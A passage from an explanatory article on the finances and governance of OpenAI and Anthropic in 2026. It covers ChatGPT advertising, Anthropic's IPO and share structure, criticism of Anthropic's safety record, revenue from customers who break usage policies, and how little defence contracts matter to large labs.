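- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
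- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance, and it promised California that it would stay in the state.

The first condition is stricter than Delaware's usual rule, which only requires directors to balance the mission against profit. The usual rule leaves directors a lot of freedom, and it probably still applies to decisions to sell to an army or carry advertising, because these are not obviously questions of safety or security.

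Musk's lawsuit was another threat to the new structure. He sought as much as $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the founders had broken a promise to their donors.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman told a Harvard audience in May 2024 that he thought of advertising as a "last resort". He found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", because users would have to wonder who was paying to influence an answer. But most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and every answer costs OpenAI money. In January 2026 the company announced it would test ads, and began showing them in the United States on 9 February.

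The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's software chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats and ad clicks. Someone who asks for a recipe might see an ad for a grocery delivery service. At launch, only adults on the free version or the cheapest paid plan saw ads, and free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

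OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see conversations, and that it would not sell them users' data. It also promised to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and not to design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. Users can see where the ads appear, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had trained a model to keep people talking. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned over the ads in February 2026. She expected the first ads to follow the rules, but feared that the company would face growing financial pressure to break them.

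By the end of August, OpenAI's ads were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. At the roughly $60 per thousand views given in early reports, that is nearly 17 billion views a year, or about 46 million a day. OpenAI's total revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year in September, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), so ads supplied about 2 percent. OpenAI could still give up that share to keep a promise. Doing so would be much harder if ads brought in the $100 billion that OpenAI was forecasting for 2030, according to an Axios report in April.

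Anthropic announced in February that Claude would stay free of ads. It argued that people tell an assistant things they would never type into a search engine. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant that depends on advertisers has a reason to steer the conversation towards a purchase instead of just exploring the causes. Anthropic added that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for making people use the product longer, when the most helpful conversation may be short. It did not rule out changing the policy, but promised to explain its reasons if it did.

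Altman called Anthropic's commercials on the subject "clearly dishonest" because they showed ads inside the answers, which OpenAI had ruled out. He also accused Anthropic of selling an expensive product to rich people, and said OpenAI needed to reach billions who can't pay for a subscription. Free access is a serious consideration for a lab that promises to benefit all of humanity, but advertising isn't necessarily the way to fund it, since business customers could subsidise free users. Refusing ads costs Anthropic fairly little, because businesses already provide most of its income.

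### Commerce, royalties and foreign governments

In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy goods inside ChatGPT and charging the shop a fee on each sale. It scaled the feature back in March 2026. A sales fee creates much the same conflict of interest as an ad, because the lab earns more if its model recommends a shop that pays.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested in January 2026 that the company might also take a share of the value of what customers discover with its models, such as a new drug. A hypothetical 2 percent royalty on a drug with $5 billion in annual sales would bring in $100 million a year, half the maximum value of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. But new drugs take years to reach patients, so royalties can't pay for the computing a lab needs now.

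Foreign governments can be customers, partners and investors at once. OpenAI is helping to develop a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and MGX, an investment company backed by the emirate, owns shares in OpenAI. After Amodei's 2025 memo about seeking Gulf money, Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic that September, and MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. These investors did not get control of either lab. But taking their money is in tension with the argument that democracies should keep the advantage in AI, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies.

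### Revenue and costs in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026. The table combines Dina's figures for OpenAI with Anthropic figures from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47 percent | Almost 50 percent |
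| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. With those costs included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI may adjust its figure differently.

The revenue figures are not directly comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps a hypothetical $20. Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost (gross reporting). For some partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share, here $80 (net reporting). Both methods give the same profit in dollars, but gross reporting makes a company look larger and its profit margin thinner. This accounting difference probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, because partners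 would have to keep about 41 percent of all Anthropic's revenue to bring its figure down to OpenAI's.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that businesses provided more than 40 percent of its revenue and consumers most of the rest. Anthropic relies on large customers. About 250 of them each spent more than $10 million in the year to the end of September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

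Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equaled 58 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Yicai's report on the amended prospectus (2026). The company had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $214 billion of that depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance, or comes with a right to cancel. OpenAI reportedly told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, but planned spending isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's contractual commitments.

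These commitments put more pressure on Anthropic than any single customer does. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for its computing even though its customers can leave at any time. About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in that time, less than the computing bill alone. Nolan reports that it had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it was in no immediate danger. But it has to keep growing fast, which gives it a reason to release new models quickly and accept customers it might otherwise turn away.

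### Anthropic's listing and who can overrule whom

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, including money from extra shares that the banks could buy. That sum is nearly 900 times what OpenAI received in gifts from 2016 to 2020.

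Google and the chip maker AMD paid $12.5 billion of this, but their purchases reduced the financing they had already promised by the same amount, so that part was not new money. Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Like Amazon's stock, their new shares carry no general voting rights.

Anthropic's five classes of shares separate ownership from control. The table draws on Zinner and on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

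| Group | What it controls | Limits on its power |
|---|---|---|
| The seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors | They can't choose the trust's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the other four directors | It doesn't vote on general matters or run the company |
| Staff, through a special class | Votes on a few specified matters | This class has no general vote |
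| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9 percent of the general vote | The founders can always outvote them |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | A share in profits | They have no vote except where the law requires one |

The trust has the strongest formal power over management, because its four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei as chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust therefore could not veto a Pentagon contract itself and would have to find directors willing to stop it. OpenAI's nonprofit board used a similar power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but could not make the dismissal last once the staff threatened to leave.

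It is less clear who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. In the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter in force before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. The post suggested that the power to dissolve the trust probably lies in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic has not published, so outsiders can't say exactly how secure the trust is.

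Public shareholders decide a vote only if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes then follow those of the ordinary shares. The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust would still choose most of the board, so an investor could not increase or reduce military sales just by buying enough shares.

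Even without votes, investors can still put pressure on management. A falling share price makes it harder to keep employees, who hold shares, and reduces what Anthropic can raise by selling more stock, which it may need to do to pay its computing bills. The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and mission, because the lower $2 million ownership threshold for listed companies now applies.

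Anthropic also put about 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the price on the second day of trading, into a public benefit fund. Each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their stake. These gifts could do a great deal of good, but they also give the charities expecting them a financial interest in the share price.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven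 Pinker and Max Tegmark.

Anthropic's prospectus supports much of the first accusation. Mowshowitz concludes that using AI to build better AI is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI speeding up research. Yicai explains that the threshold is two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic had not found that any existing model met it.

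Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make things worse. When it changed its policy in February, it said that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped while others carried on. Amodei has since asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the labs can discuss safety with each other. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

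This is the replaceability argument again, which is weaker for a market leader than for George the chemist. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any specialist AI lab in the third quarter, so its rivals would notice if it slowed down, and some might feel less need to hurry. Others would probably take its customers and speed up. The statement doesn't settle what Anthropic should do instead, partly because its signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster.

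### Income from customers who break the rules

Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, or roughly 8 to 12 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The company warned that stricter enforcement may reduce revenue and growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

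The 5 to 7 percent estimate would include a company that resold access without permission and a business whose other use was entirely proper, so it doesn't measure how much use was dangerous. Anthropic also wouldn't lose all this income by enforcing its rules, since some customers would change their behaviour and stay. But the figure leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch.

The main financial test of Anthropic's rules is outside its military work. Refusing the Pentagon put a small contract at risk and won the company public admiration. Cutting off thousands of ordinary customers under these rules could cost far more, and hardly anyone would notice if Anthropic was slow to do it. A listed company also has to explain slower growth to investors every quarter. Anthropic could show that it takes the rules seriously by publishing how many of these customers it warns or removes, and how quickly.

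### How much defence income matters

The Pentagon agreement's $200 million ceiling equals 0.6 percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in nine months. That percentage overstates the agreement's importance, because the agreement was to last two years. Spread evenly over that term, the ceiling comes to $75 million for nine months, or about 0.2 percent of what Anthropic earned. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned an average of $184 million a day, slightly less than the full ceiling.

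| Source of income | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn as much in the third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon agreement at its full ceiling | $200 million | 26 hours |
| Customers who broke Anthropic's rules, nine months | $1.7–2.3 billion | 9 to 13 days |
| Palantir's government revenue in 2025 | About $2.4 billion | 13 days |

Palantir shows what a company can earn by building itself around this market. It was founded in 2003 and has long sold software to intelligence agencies, armed forces and other public bodies. Governments provided a little over half of its $4.5 billion revenue in 2025, and its revenue from them had grown by about 50 percent in a year. If Anthropic took over all of that government business, its own revenue would rise by only about 3.5 percent.

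The military market could grow. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. If the Army spent the full amount evenly, it would pay $1 billion a year. Anthropic earned that much in less than six days in the third quarter. Defence income would become important to a lab of this size only if military spending on AI models grew many times over or the lab's commercial sales collapsed.

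Anthropic therefore doesn't need defence money to survive. Nor does OpenAI, despite its heavy losses. The full $200 million from its one-year Pentagon agreement would cover only about 40 hours of losses at the third-quarter rate. Either lab may have other reasons to sell to the military, such as wanting democracies to be well armed or hoping to influence how armies use AI, and it has to defend the sale on those grounds.

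The strongest financial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms is fear of losing other business. Anthropic told a court that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. A lab could therefore sign to protect its commercial income from such measures even if it did not need the government as a customer.

A smaller lab may need the money. For a start-up with $50 million in annual sales, $100 million a year from the Pentagon would triple its income. Armed forces also sometimes pay for development before a product is finished, and a military customer can reassure other buyers about security. Anthropic was nearly that small at the end of 2023, when its revenue was running at about $100 million a year. It had no announced defence agreement then, because investors covered its losses. A lab that can't attract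 such investors has a better excuse for selling to an army. But if the army provided two-thirds of its income, the lab could hardly insist on Anthropic's two exceptions.
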